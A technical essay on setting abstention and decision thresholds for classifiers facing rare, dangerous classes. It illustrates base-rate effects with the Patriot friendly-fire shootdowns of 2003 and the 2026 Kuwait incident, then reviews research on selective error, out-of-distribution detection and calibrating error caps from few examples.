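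Rules of engagement written in words tend to have the same problem. Ralston gives an example that permits an attack if either visual observation or type recognition indicates a hostile and neither IFF nor the network indicates a friend. With the invented sensors, this rule would permit attacks on 55.6% of hostiles and 1.7% of friends. Those rates are almost identical to those of the best rule for equal numbers of friends and hostiles, so the rule would work well in that situation. If 99% of aircraft were friends, it would permit attacks on about three friends for every hostile.

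A base rate can also go out of date within hours. Suppose an aircraft doesn't answer IFF, nobody can identify it by sight, and type recognition and the network both classify it as hostile. Together, this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 54. During a raid in which half the aircraft are enemies, the aircraft is 98% likely to be hostile. If the raid ends and only one aircraft in 100 is an enemy, the same evidence makes it 35% likely to be hostile. A crew still using the raid's threshold would fire. A crew that carried a quiet day's threshold into the raid would make the opposite mistake, which is just as serious, and never declare anything hostile.

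### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

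Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties amid those nine missile engagements. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, though it was closer to 4,600. About 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so they had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The board pointed out that with so many chances, even a very low probability of failure could lead to deaths.

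Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If we count all nine missile engagements as correct, Patriot's computers, crews and procedures together achieved a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, some 75 times as high as the best reading in Ralston's example. Yet 2 of the 11 targets engaged were friendly. A system that met a 1% cap on declaring friends hostile could have declared 410 of those flights hostile. This calculation gives a fair idea of how little room for error such a low base rate leaves, but it is crude. Many flights never came near a battery while others passed several, and two errors are too few to measure a rate.

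Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, made the same point at the time without mathematics. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he said, "Almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British," and argued that if Patriot could not tell missiles from aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

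The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, when hostile tracks are common and a crew has no time to examine each one, but it was a poor match for a month in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found a similar mismatch. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, rather than the threat Iraq was known to pose. Broad criteria make sense for a battery that might face any enemy, but in this war they let more friendly flight paths pass for a missile's, in exchange for protection against weapons Iraq may not have had. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no actual anti-radiation missile attack, so the base rate for that label was probably far lower than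 one in 4,000.

The Tornado also gave no friendly signal. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed a faulty transponder and said that the crew fired in perceived self-defence and followed its existing procedures and rules. How much a crew should infer from a missing reply depends on how often friendly transponders fail. With Ralston's invented 40% failure rate, silence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If only 1% of friends failed to reply, the ratio would be 90. The Defense Science Board gives no failure rate for 2003, but it says that Mode IV, the military version of IFF then in use, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Anyone who had seen those exercises had good reason to treat silence as weak evidence.

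The crew also lacked information from outside the battery. The British inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit. That equipment would have given the crew a wider picture of the surrounding airspace. More broadly, the Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems often could not share or match their tracks, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone" on the battlefield.

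In Ralston's terms, a battery disconnected from the network has lost a sensor. An aircraft that a working network cannot identify is somewhat suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 3. When the battery is disconnected, friends and enemies alike go unidentified, so the ratio is 1. A rule written for a connected battery would still treat the missing identification as a sign of hostility. If the IFF system is also unreliable, a missing IFF reply and a missing network identification could look like two independent warnings, when both should mean very little.

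A better estimate of the base rate might not have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board describes complex chains of failures and says that there is often too little data to determine exact causes. A friendly reply from the Tornado would probably have prevented the engagement whatever the thresholds were. The F/A-18 is harder to explain by the base rate alone, because a jet and a ballistic missile should look very different on radar. Even a sensible threshold can fail when the sensor data contain a large error.

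The board wanted a repaired IFF system and better links between units, which would improve the evidence. It also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Being in a corridor is evidence that an aircraft is friendly, and corridors also change the base rate for a battery elsewhere. Commanders can go further and keep friendly aircraft out of an area altogether. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the danger of shooting friends as the main constraint on using defensive fighters and missiles in the same area. Commanders can therefore choose the base rate to some degree, though separating fighters from missiles reduces their tactical freedom.

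For Patriot, the board recommended more operator control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to make it possible. The natural way to apply that advice is to put aircraft engagements under manual control and keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles, because the two kinds of target have very different base rates and leave different amounts of time to respond. An operator who knows that friendly jets are returning can also use a base rate that the software lacks. This helps only if somebody tells the operator about the jets, and if the operator does more than approve the machine's recommendation. MIT Technology Review explained that the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at a Patriot control station. An icon that means "anti-radiation missile" doesn't show how strong the evidence is or how many such missiles anyone has seen that week.

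### Kuwait in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 local time, early in the war between the United States and Iran. According to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

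Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, contained no investigation findings. Its entry for the three jets cited only CENTCOM's March statement.

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American jets shortly after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). CENTCOM declined to comment while the investigation was open. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) described unverified video of the incident that appeared to show a fighter attacking at close range. In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who claimed to have bombed a US base in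 Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets and caused the confusion. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reported their claim and noted that the story of the lone Kuwaiti F/A-18 also remained uncorroborated.

If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a human pilot made the final identification, possibly by eye. Both aircraft types carry IFF equipment, and The Aviationist suggested that wrong codes or a malfunction might have caused the first confusion. It added that a failed IFF check alone does not justify firing, and that Western militaries normally require visual identification when other means fail. A former F/A-18 pilot interviewed by Newdick could not see how anyone could make the mistake, unless perhaps ground controllers had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot "has seen what he wanted to see".

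New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* is a commentary that connects the shootdown with military AI. No official finding attributes the shootdown to an algorithm, and the most detailed press account doesn't involve one.

The base rate could have contributed, though probably in a different way than in 2003. Enemy aircraft were a real threat that week. A Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack an air base, Newdick reports. A Kuwaiti pilot who had just heard of intruders would have been right to expect more enemies than usual and to act on weaker evidence. But the F-15Es seem to have been helping to defend Kuwait, so an Iranian attack would have brought in more American aircraft as well as more Iranian ones. A pilot who accounted only for the additional Iranian aircraft would have overestimated the share of aircraft that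 were hostile.

A single mistaken identification could also account for all three losses, if the pilot decided that the whole formation was Iranian. Ralston's model treats each aircraft as a separate case, so it would underestimate the risk of losing several at once.

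## Why abstaining on low confidence can fail the rare class

Costs and base rates determine where the two limits should lie, but a system abstains only on cases whose scores fall between them. If the model scores a rare case as it would a clearly ordinary one, the score falls far below the lower limit and the system clears the case without review.

### How a tiny error rate can hide most of the misses

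Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are rare. It abstains on 10,000 cases, including 40 rare ones, and decides the other 990,000. Of the 60 rare cases it decides, it classifies 15 correctly and misses 45. If it raises no false alarms, its selective risk is 45 in 990,000, or about 0.0045%, even though it misclassifies 75% of the rare cases it decides.

That 75% is the class-conditional selective error. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, define it for class i as

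R_i = P(h(X) ≠ Y | Y = i and h(X) ≠ 0)

where X is a case, Y is its true class and h(X) is the system's answer, with 0 standing for abstention. It equals the share of the class that the system gets wrong divided by the share it decides, which here is 45% ÷ 60%.

The system's answers look excellent when checked one label at a time. All 15 alarms are correct, and more than 99.99% of the cleared cases are ordinary. Rava and Gang warn about this kind of check. It groups cases by the label they received, so the results can look good for both labels even when the system misjudges most of one class.

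Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, divide by the whole class instead, which gives 45%. Rava and Gang object that a system can keep that figure low by rarely deciding anything. Both figures seem worth reporting. If a reliable reviewer receives every abstained case in time, 45% is the share of rare cases missed overall, while 75% shows how far to trust the system when it decides alone. Neither figure depends on the base rate, so, like Ralston's 1% caps, neither shows how many alarms are true.

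### Confident errors

More abstention does not necessarily lower this error rate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard classifiers on five data sets where the correct label usually occurs with a misleading feature. The tasks were identifying hair colour in celebrity photos, water birds in bird photos, fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, toxic online comments, and the logical relation between two sentences. They split each data set into groups by label and feature. In the celebrity photos (CelebA), blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images, and the classifiers tended to do worst on them.

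Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and they matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. The model classifies their X-rays as healthy with high confidence, so it doesn't abstain.

Average accuracy rose with more abstention on all five data sets, but accuracy for the worst group fell on CelebA. On the bird, X-ray and comment data sets, worst-group accuracy rose at some abstention rates and fell at others. In the sentence task, abstaining on half the examples raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the second-worst group's accuracy more, from 77% to 95%.

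Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. A model that abstains below a confidence threshold τ drops every case with a margin between −τ and τ, but keeps the confident errors, which have margins below −τ. They proved that for many symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, raising τ improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more and reduces it if it starts lower.

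The table applies this to two invented bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary cases make up 99% of the total and have an average margin of 2. Rare cases have an average margin of −0.5.

| Limit τ | Ordinary cases decided | Accuracy on those | Rare cases decided | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 30.9% | 97.1% |
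| 1 | 84.3% | 99.8% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 99.99% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |

The last column makes abstention look very effective, which is partly right because abstaining never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Of every 100 rare cases, the system gets 69 wrong at first, then 31, then 7. But accuracy falls because abstaining removes correct answers even faster than wrong ones. To get down to 7 errors, the system also has to hand over half of all ordinary cases. If reviewers could handle only 5% of cases, the limit would be about 0.4 and the system would still get 54 of every 100 rare cases wrong.

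Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread them randomly across groups. The classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. A similar pattern may affect Queen of Hearts, the ECG model tested in Sweden, which would still miss many blocked arteries if it abstained on middling scores.

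### A rule that gives rare classes equal weight

Chow's rule minimises pooled errors, so it gives little weight to a class that contributes few of them. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) replaces that objective with the balanced error, the average of the class-conditional selective errors. The system in the million-case example has a balanced error of 37.5%, the average of 75% and 0%.

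When errors are pooled across classes, every mistake counts the same, so the best policy is to abstain where a mistake is most likely. Under balanced error, a mistake's weight depends on how many cases of its class the system decides. One more miss adds 1/60 to the rare-class error if the system decides 60 rare cases, but 1/6 if it decides only six. Each abstention therefore changes the weight of other mistakes in its class, and a single confidence limit cannot account for this.

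The best rule uses the probability η of each class, given the evidence. The classes may be sorted into groups, such as frequent and rare. Each class also has a number α, proportional to the share of all cases that are in its group and that the system decides. The classifier picks the class with the highest η/α, which favours groups with few decided cases. It abstains if

highest η/α < sum over all classes of (1/α − μ)η − c

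where c is the cost of an abstention and μ is an adjustment that makes each group's coverage match its α. The right-hand side depends on all the class probabilities, so the confidence required for an answer varies from case to case. If there are only two classes, each in its own group, the rule simplifies to one fixed limit per class. A threshold pair can therefore still be the best rule for a two-class system, but its limits should not generally require the same confidence for both answers. Rava and Gang likewise proved that a threshold pair on the likelihood ratio minimises abstention when each class has its own error limit, with random choices at the boundaries if necessary.

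Balanced error also makes an implicit assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If we ignore abstention, minimising balanced error means labelling a case "rare" when its probability of being rare exceeds the share of rare cases among those decided. If 60 of 990,000 decided cases were rare, that cut-off would be about 1 in 16,500, which treats one miss as equal to roughly 16,500 false alarms. The ratio comes from how rare the class is, not how dangerous it is. It might suit a cheap blood test, but an air-defence crew that used it would fire on aircraft that were almost certainly friendly.

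Narasimhan and colleagues' "plug-in" method approximates the best rule without retraining the model. It starts with a guess for α, applies the resulting rule to labelled data, measures each group's coverage and uses those values as the new α. After several rounds, it repeats the process with other values of μ and keeps the rule with the lowest balanced error. Another version of the method gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher error.

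The tests of both versions used ImageNet-LT, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, some with very few examples. Classes with at most 20 training images counted as rare and made up about 2% of the data. The table gives errors averaged over a range of abstention rates, and lower is better.

| Method on ImageNet-LT | Balanced error | Error in the worse group |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.409 | 0.685 |
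| Chow's rule, reweighted training | 0.213 | 0.274 |
| Chow's rule, worst-group training | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.205 | 0.248 |
| Plug-in for the worse group | 0.198 | 0.213 |

Chow's rule had a higher error on rare classes than on frequent ones, where the two figures imply an error of about 0.13. The worst-group plug-in reduced the worse group's error by more than two thirds, while the other group's error was about 0.18. That is a good trade-off if the rare classes matter, although Chow's rule had the lowest pooled error.

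The results may be harder to repeat for a class that makes up one case in 100,000. The researchers tuned and tested their methods on photos from a collection with equal numbers of every class, then weighted the photos to imitate the imbalance. Hospitals and air forces rarely have that many rare cases for tuning and testing.

### What thresholds and retraining can fix

The class-specific thresholds that Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) proposed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* are the easiest remedy to apply, because they don't require changing the model. If the model overestimates the probability of one class where classes overlap, a higher threshold for that class stops it from accepting cases it should reject. If it underestimates the probability of the other class, a lower threshold stops it from rejecting cases needlessly. Their search starts with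 no rejections and raises the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the step that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection. They acknowledge that this may not find the best combination.

Their experiment also favoured the method, because they chose the limits using the same 5,820 test pixels on which they reported the results. A single limit is a special case of class-specific limits, so class-specific limits could hardly do worse on those pixels. Their search also maximises pooled accuracy, which 45 misses would scarcely affect in the million-case example.

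Setting the thresholds by the error rate within each class avoids that problem. Kalan and colleagues define one region that must contain, say, 99% of ordinary cases and another that must contain 99% of rare ones. The system abstains where the regions overlap, and the aim is to keep this overlap as small as possible. In Rava and Gang's test on US recidivism data, a conventional classifier with a 25% limit on one type of error went well above 25% on the other, while their version with abstention typically kept both below 25%.

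Such guarantees require more abstention, and can require much more if the model ranks many rare cases as ordinary. To include 99% of blocked arteries, the Swedish hospital's lower limit would have to fall far below 0.10, into a group of patients in which fewer than 1% had a blocked artery. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats ranking error as a separate reason why selective classifiers fall short, alongside noise in the data, limits of the model, small samples and changed conditions in use. A better model or another test might correct a bad ranking, but moving a threshold cannot.

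Reweighting makes training errors on rare classes count for more. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that adding Chow's rule to a reweighted model still doesn't minimise balanced error, because the weights reflect how common each group is overall, when they should reflect how many of its cases the system decides. This made little difference to the balanced error on ImageNet-LT, but on CIFAR-100 the worse group's error was 0.570 with reweighting and 0.321 with the worst-group plug-in.

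Reweighting also distorts the scores. Suppose a class makes up 0.01% of cases, and training gives both classes equal total weight. A case with a true 1% chance of being rare then gets a score of about 99%. If the hospital applied an upper limit of 0.9 to that score, it would act on cases that are 99% likely to be ordinary. The designer can correct this by converting the scores back into ordinary probabilities before applying cost-based limits.

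Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group the model currently handles worst. Jones and colleagues found that it made accuracy much more similar across groups before the model abstained on any cases. Abstaining then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. On ImageNet-LT, worst-group training combined with plain Chow's rule did about as well as the best plug-in method.

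This looks like the most promising remedy when the groups are known, because it reduces the confident errors themselves. But it needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to notice that chest tubes mislead the model before training can correct for it.

Replacing the confidence score is less reliable. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They first measured confidence as the gap between the match scores of the top two classes. With a target of answering 80% of the bird photos, the models answered the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Using only the best match's score cut this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate among answered photos by about 2 points.

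On another data set, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the models, adding random noise to the original score gave a better combination of even coverage and low error.

Equal coverage across groups is not always desirable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, abstention can amplify existing disparities. This harms healthy patients with unusual ECGs, who may wait longer for no benefit. But if the group is the dangerous class, a designer with good reviewers wants the system to abstain on it more often. Sahoo and colleagues show that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the score is independent of group membership, and such a score would be useless for finding the rare class.

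### Rare cases unlike anything in training

All of these remedies need at least some examples of the rare cases. There are none for a type of missile that entered service after training, so the system has to abstain because the input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution. Abstaining on ambiguous inputs does not cover this case. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) points out that even an expert with complete knowledge of the subject could not be certain about a truly ambiguous input from the available data. Another measurement may resolve the ambiguity, whereas an unfamiliar input may need a person who knows what it is, and eventually new training data.

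A confidence score can rank unfamiliar cases in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a model knows only classes A and B, but a third class also exists:

| Input | True chance of A | True chance of B | True chance of the unseen class | Model's probabilities for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% and 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 56% and 44% |

The model must divide 100% between A and B, so it assigns 90% to A for input 1, which probably belongs to neither. An 80% confidence threshold would make it answer on input 1 and abstain on input 2. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. If the aim is to reject a single unseen class, and the true probability of the most likely known class is held fixed, higher confidence is a reason to abstain.

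They also derived the best rule for a system that meets both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. It abstains if

a × (1 − highest known-class probability) + b × (likelihood ratio of unfamiliar to familiar) > c

where a is the cost of a wrong answer on a familiar input, b the cost of answering an unfamiliar one and c the cost of abstaining on a familiar one. If the likelihood ratio is high enough, the system should abstain even when the model is almost certain of its answer.

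That ratio is hard to estimate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors do not measure it. Some detectors use the model's uncertainty about which known class to choose, so they flag familiar but ambiguous inputs and pass unfamiliar ones that the model classifies confidently. Others measure how far an input's learned features lie from those of the training data. But a classifier learns features that separate its known classes, and these may not distinguish a new class from a known one.

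In one test, Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Keeping only the most useful features raised detection scores on larger models by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features chosen for one kind of image did worse on others. Combining several models, using larger models and more data, training on stand-in examples of unfamiliar inputs, and adding an "unseen" class did not solve the underlying problem either.

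Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. That may be too pessimistic for inputs that look very strange, since they accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. For rare and dangerous classes, though, the difficult cases are the ones that matter. The classifier will probably recognize a new missile if it resembles known missiles, so its novelty does little harm. But if the missile resembles an airliner, the classifier may clear it with high confidence, and a detector that relies on the same features has little evidence that the object is unfamiliar.

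An operator can estimate the likelihood ratio by comparing the training data with inputs recorded from the deployed system. *SCOD* (2024) explains that these inputs do not need labels. This is practical if unfamiliar inputs are fairly common. But if a dangerous subtype occurs once in a million cases, a recording of 100,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

The recording will also contain many harmless differences from the training data, such as images from a new scanner. Suppose 10,000 of a million inputs come from that scanner and one other input belongs to a dangerous new subtype. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would send 10,001 cases for review to find that one.

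## Setting thresholds from few rare examples

A classifier that catches all 60 of the rare cases in its test set could still have a miss rate of several per cent. A classifier that misses one rare case in 50 would catch 60 in a row about 30% of the time, and one that misses one in 20 would do so about 5% of the time.

### How many examples a limit takes

If the true miss rate is a, the chance of catching n independent rare cases in a row is (1 − a)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a, a designer needs this chance to be 5% or less, which means

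n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a)

A limit of 1% therefore takes 299 rare examples and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, provided the classifier catches every one. Each miss raises the number.

| Limit on the miss rate | Examples needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the first column. After n rare cases without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. The figure 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a trial of 300 patients gives 1% even for a side effect that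 the drug never causes. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other levels. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6, and a 1% limit takes 459 examples without a miss.

Only rare cases count towards these totals. If one case in 100,000 belongs to the rare class, finding 299 of them means collecting and labeling about 30 million cases. The Swedish chest-pain study included 467 cases of blocked arteries, which is enough for a 1% limit only if none is missed, so the hospital could clear only patients who scored below all 467.

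### Capping one error

Neyman–Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious error and then minimizes the rate of the other. For a dangerous rare class, the designer would cap the miss rate and accept however many false alarms that requires, without having to quantify the harm from either error.

A threshold chosen to miss 5% of the labelled rare cases has roughly even odds of breaking a 5% cap in use, because a sample is about as likely to understate the threshold's true error as to overstate it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the equivalent method on 1,000 simulated data sets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several held-out parts of the data, did no better.

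The method requires the miss rate measured on held-out examples to be well below the cap. The designer trains the model without half of the rare examples, then scores that half and sorts the scores. Only a few of these examples may fall below the threshold, few enough that a classifier with a true miss rate above the cap would rarely do as well. With 30 held-out examples and a cap of 20%, at most two may fall below the threshold, which is a measured miss rate of 6.7%, a third of the cap.

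Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Their data had 6,365 observations, and in only 60 of them did a mass killing begin the following year. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30, too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. For the best of three models, Tong and colleagues suggested capping the miss rate at 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. That could mean about 2,500 false alarms for 60 real cases. More training data would reduce the false alarms but not strengthen the guarantee on misses, which depends only on the held-out rare examples.

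### Capping both errors

A hospital may be unwilling to accept 40% false alarms and want a cap on both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A system that has to decide every case can be unable to meet both caps. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 2 apart. A threshold halfway between them gets 16% of each class wrong. Moving it until misses fall to 10% raises false alarms to 24%, so no threshold can keep both at 10%.

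Abstaining on scores within about 0.4 of the midpoint solves the problem. Of every 100 cases in either class, the system then gets about 73 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 19, so the class-conditional selective error is 8 out of 81, or about 10%.

A designer who knew both curves could calculate that band. Rava and Gang developed a procedure for designers who have only labelled cases:

1. The designer splits the cases into a training set and a separate calibration set, and trains the scoring model on the training set only.
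2. Every pair of scores in the calibration set becomes a candidate threshold pair. Pairs with no lower limit or no upper limit also count.
3. For each pair, the designer counts right and wrong decisions within each class and tests whether they are strong enough evidence that the selective error in that class is below its cap. A pair has to pass for both classes.
4. From all the pairs that pass, the designer takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. This combination decides every case that any passing pair would decide, and Rava and Gang proved that it passes too. If the two limits cross, the system uses a single threshold and never abstains.
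5. If no pair passes, or the calibration set has no examples of one class, the system abstains on everything.

The test in step 3 asks how much better an error rate below the cap would explain the counts than an error rate exactly at the cap. With e errors, k correct decisions and a cap of α, the evidence is

B = the average, over all rates r between 0 and α, of (r/α)ᵉ × ((1 − r)/(1 − α))ᵏ

Correct decisions raise B and errors lower it. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value. A calibration set of 1,000 cases yields about half a million candidate pairs, so a critical value meant for testing a single pair would be too low and would let some bad pairs pass by luck. Rava and Gang proved that a single random process in each class bounds the evidence for all the bad pairs at once. They could therefore calculate one critical value that covers the search, however many pairs it includes.

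By default, both selective errors are within their caps with 95% probability. This holds even if the scoring model is poor, because a poor model causes more abstention rather than more errors. It also holds if the base rate changes, so an air-defence unit would not have to recalibrate its caps when a raid ends, although the share of alarms that are true would change.

The number of rare examples is a harder constraint here than in the table above, because only the cases the system decides count as evidence. For a 1% cap, the test requires at least 366 error-free decisions about rare cases, and about 530 are always enough. If the system abstains on half of the rare cases, the calibration set needs about twice that many rare cases.

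### What the guarantee costs

Rava and Gang tested the procedure on the two bell curves, with 500 calibration examples from each class and caps of 10%. It abstained on 42.2% of cases, compared with 19.4% for an ideal rule based on the true curves. More than half of the procedure's abstentions therefore resulted from learning the limits from data. When the averages were 3 apart instead of 2, the procedure abstained on only 1.7% of cases and the ideal rule on none.

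Rava and Gang compared their procedure with a method by Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava that picks thresholds that keep errors in the calibration data within the caps, but leaves no safety margin. That method abstained less, but it exceeded at least one cap in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were. Rava and Gang's procedure did so in at most 0.5% of runs.

This comparison makes the simpler method look worse than it probably was. With 500 examples per class, an error rate near 10% typically varies by one to two percentage points from sample to sample, so many of the runs that exceeded the 10% cap probably had error rates of only 11% or 12%. With 50 rare examples, the typical variation would be four points or more, and the margin would matter much more. Rava and Gang's procedure was also allowed to fail in 5% of runs but failed in only 0.5%, so some of its extra abstention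 was unnecessary.

On real data, the procedure can abstain much more often. With the US recidivism records and caps of 25%, it abstained on 64% of people. With caps of 20%, it abstained on 95.8%, and in 570 of 1,000 random splits it abstained on everyone. The calibration set had 4,000 people, so the main cause of the high abstention rate was probably that the two groups look alike on the few facts the model used, and collecting more records would not have helped much.

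Kalan and colleagues worked out how fast more data helps when the designer learns the decision rules and their limits from the same cases. The abstention beyond the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to

√(d / n)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of labelled cases and d is the complexity of the family of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Halving the excess takes four times as many cases. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, although that proof assumes two equally common classes.

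The guarantee is weaker for rare classes than this formula suggests. The method may exceed each cap by some slack, and the slack for a class shrinks with √(d / nⱼ), where nⱼ counts only the examples from that class. If 100 of a million cases are rare, the slack on misses is roughly 100 times the slack on false alarms. The proof leaves a constant in the slack unspecified. If it were 1, a family with a complexity of 10 and 100 rare examples would have a slack of about 77 percentage points, so a 5% cap on misses would allow a miss rate of up to 82%. The theorem shows how errors scale, but nobody could use it to certify a filter.

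Their experiments have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In a data set of 310 patients with and without spinal disease, they set both caps at 5%. Their best method abstained on 26% of patients and averaged a 4.7% error on healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points over ten runs. Each test included only 30 healthy patients, so one mistake changed the error by more than three points.

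Rava and Gang avoid the dependence on complexity by fixing the score before they calibrate, so they have only two limits to learn. This seems the better approach when there are few rare examples. They list how to divide these examples between training and calibration as an unsolved question.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction makes a classifier abstain when it has too few examples to rule out a label. The method measures how strange a new case would be with each possible label, for instance by how low a probability the model gives that label. It then calculates what share of the labelled cases are at least as strange, and rules the label out if the share is too small. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat the result as a classifier that answers only when exactly one label is left. It abstains if both labels remain, because the case is ambiguous, or if neither does, because the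 case is unlike anything in the data.

The designer can cap the miss rate by comparing each new case only with examples of the rare class. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* that, with m examples of a label and a cap of α, this method can never rule that label out if m + 1 is less than 1/α. With a 5% cap and fewer than 19 rare examples, it cannot rule out the rare class for any case.

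The conformal guarantee needs only 19 examples, rather than the 59 in the table, because it holds on average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. A hospital has only one such set. If it sets its limit at the lowest score among 19 rare examples, there is a 38% chance that its true miss rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows the same scatter in simulations and proposes a stricter limit that accounts for it.

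When examples are few, a threshold needs a correction to meet even the average guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tests filters that should catch 90% of unsupported citations. With 25 calibration examples, a threshold taken straight from the data caught 84.8% on average, while the conformal version caught 92.2%. With 200 examples, they caught 89.6% and 90.1%. Individual thresholds of either kind could still fall short of 90%.

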